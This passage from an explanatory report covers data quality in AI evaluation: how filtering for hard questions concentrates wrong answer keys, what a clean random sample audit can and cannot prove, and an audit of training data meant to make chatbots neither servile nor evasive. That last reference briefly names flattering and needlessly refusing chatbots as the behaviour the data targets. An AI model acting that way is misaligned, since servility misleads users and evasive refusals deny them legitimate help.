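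Selecting hard questions can also select faulty ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a general test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On a few, all or nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in some of these cases the test was flawed.

Zhou and colleagues also kept only fixed-answer questions that other models had always failed, so their human review had to guard against wrong answer keys. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions have a wrong key. If models always fail 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the filter keeps 585 questions, 90 of them with a wrong key. The share of questions with a wrong key rises from 1% to about 15%.

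### What a sample audit proves

If experts read a random sample of 300 accepted items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the defect rate among all accepted items is below about 1% (3 divided by the sample size). This is because, if the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 sound items in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Of the 8,088 analyses in the example, up to about 80 could still be faulty after a clean audit.

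The 1% upper limit assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. It rises to about 1.25% if they catch 80% of faults and to about 2% if they catch half. Finding even a few faults also raises it. If the reviewers find three faults in 300 items, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 items without finding a fault.

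Auditing the data with the same critic that filtered it would show very little, because the critic would probably accept most of the same items again. A random sample can also miss the items that most need checking. The hardest level makes up 1.8% of the German dataset, so a sample of 300 would contain only five or six of those items. A developer who wants to check them has to sample that level separately.

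Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, did such an audit outside law, on data for training chatbots to be neither servile nor evasive. After a small critic model and then four graduate students had filtered the items, another student and a different model separately audited a random sample of those accepted. They checked for unrealistic scenarios, model answers that distorted the scenario, and badly chosen examples of poor answers.

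The student found these faults in 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.9% of the items respectively, and the model found them in 5.6%, 7.4% and 8.8%. By the student's count, between 4.9% and 10.8% of the accepted items had at least one fault, depending on how often the faults occurred in the same item.

The two earlier checks had removed 8.8% of the candidates. Even if every removed item was faulty, the student's figures imply that the checks caught at most about two-thirds of the faulty items, and possibly less than half. Wang and colleagues consider the student more reliable than the model because the model reported more faults on all nine of the audit's criteria. But the same pattern would appear if the student had overlooked faults that the model found. Someone would have to re-examine the items on which the two disagreed to determine which was more reliable.
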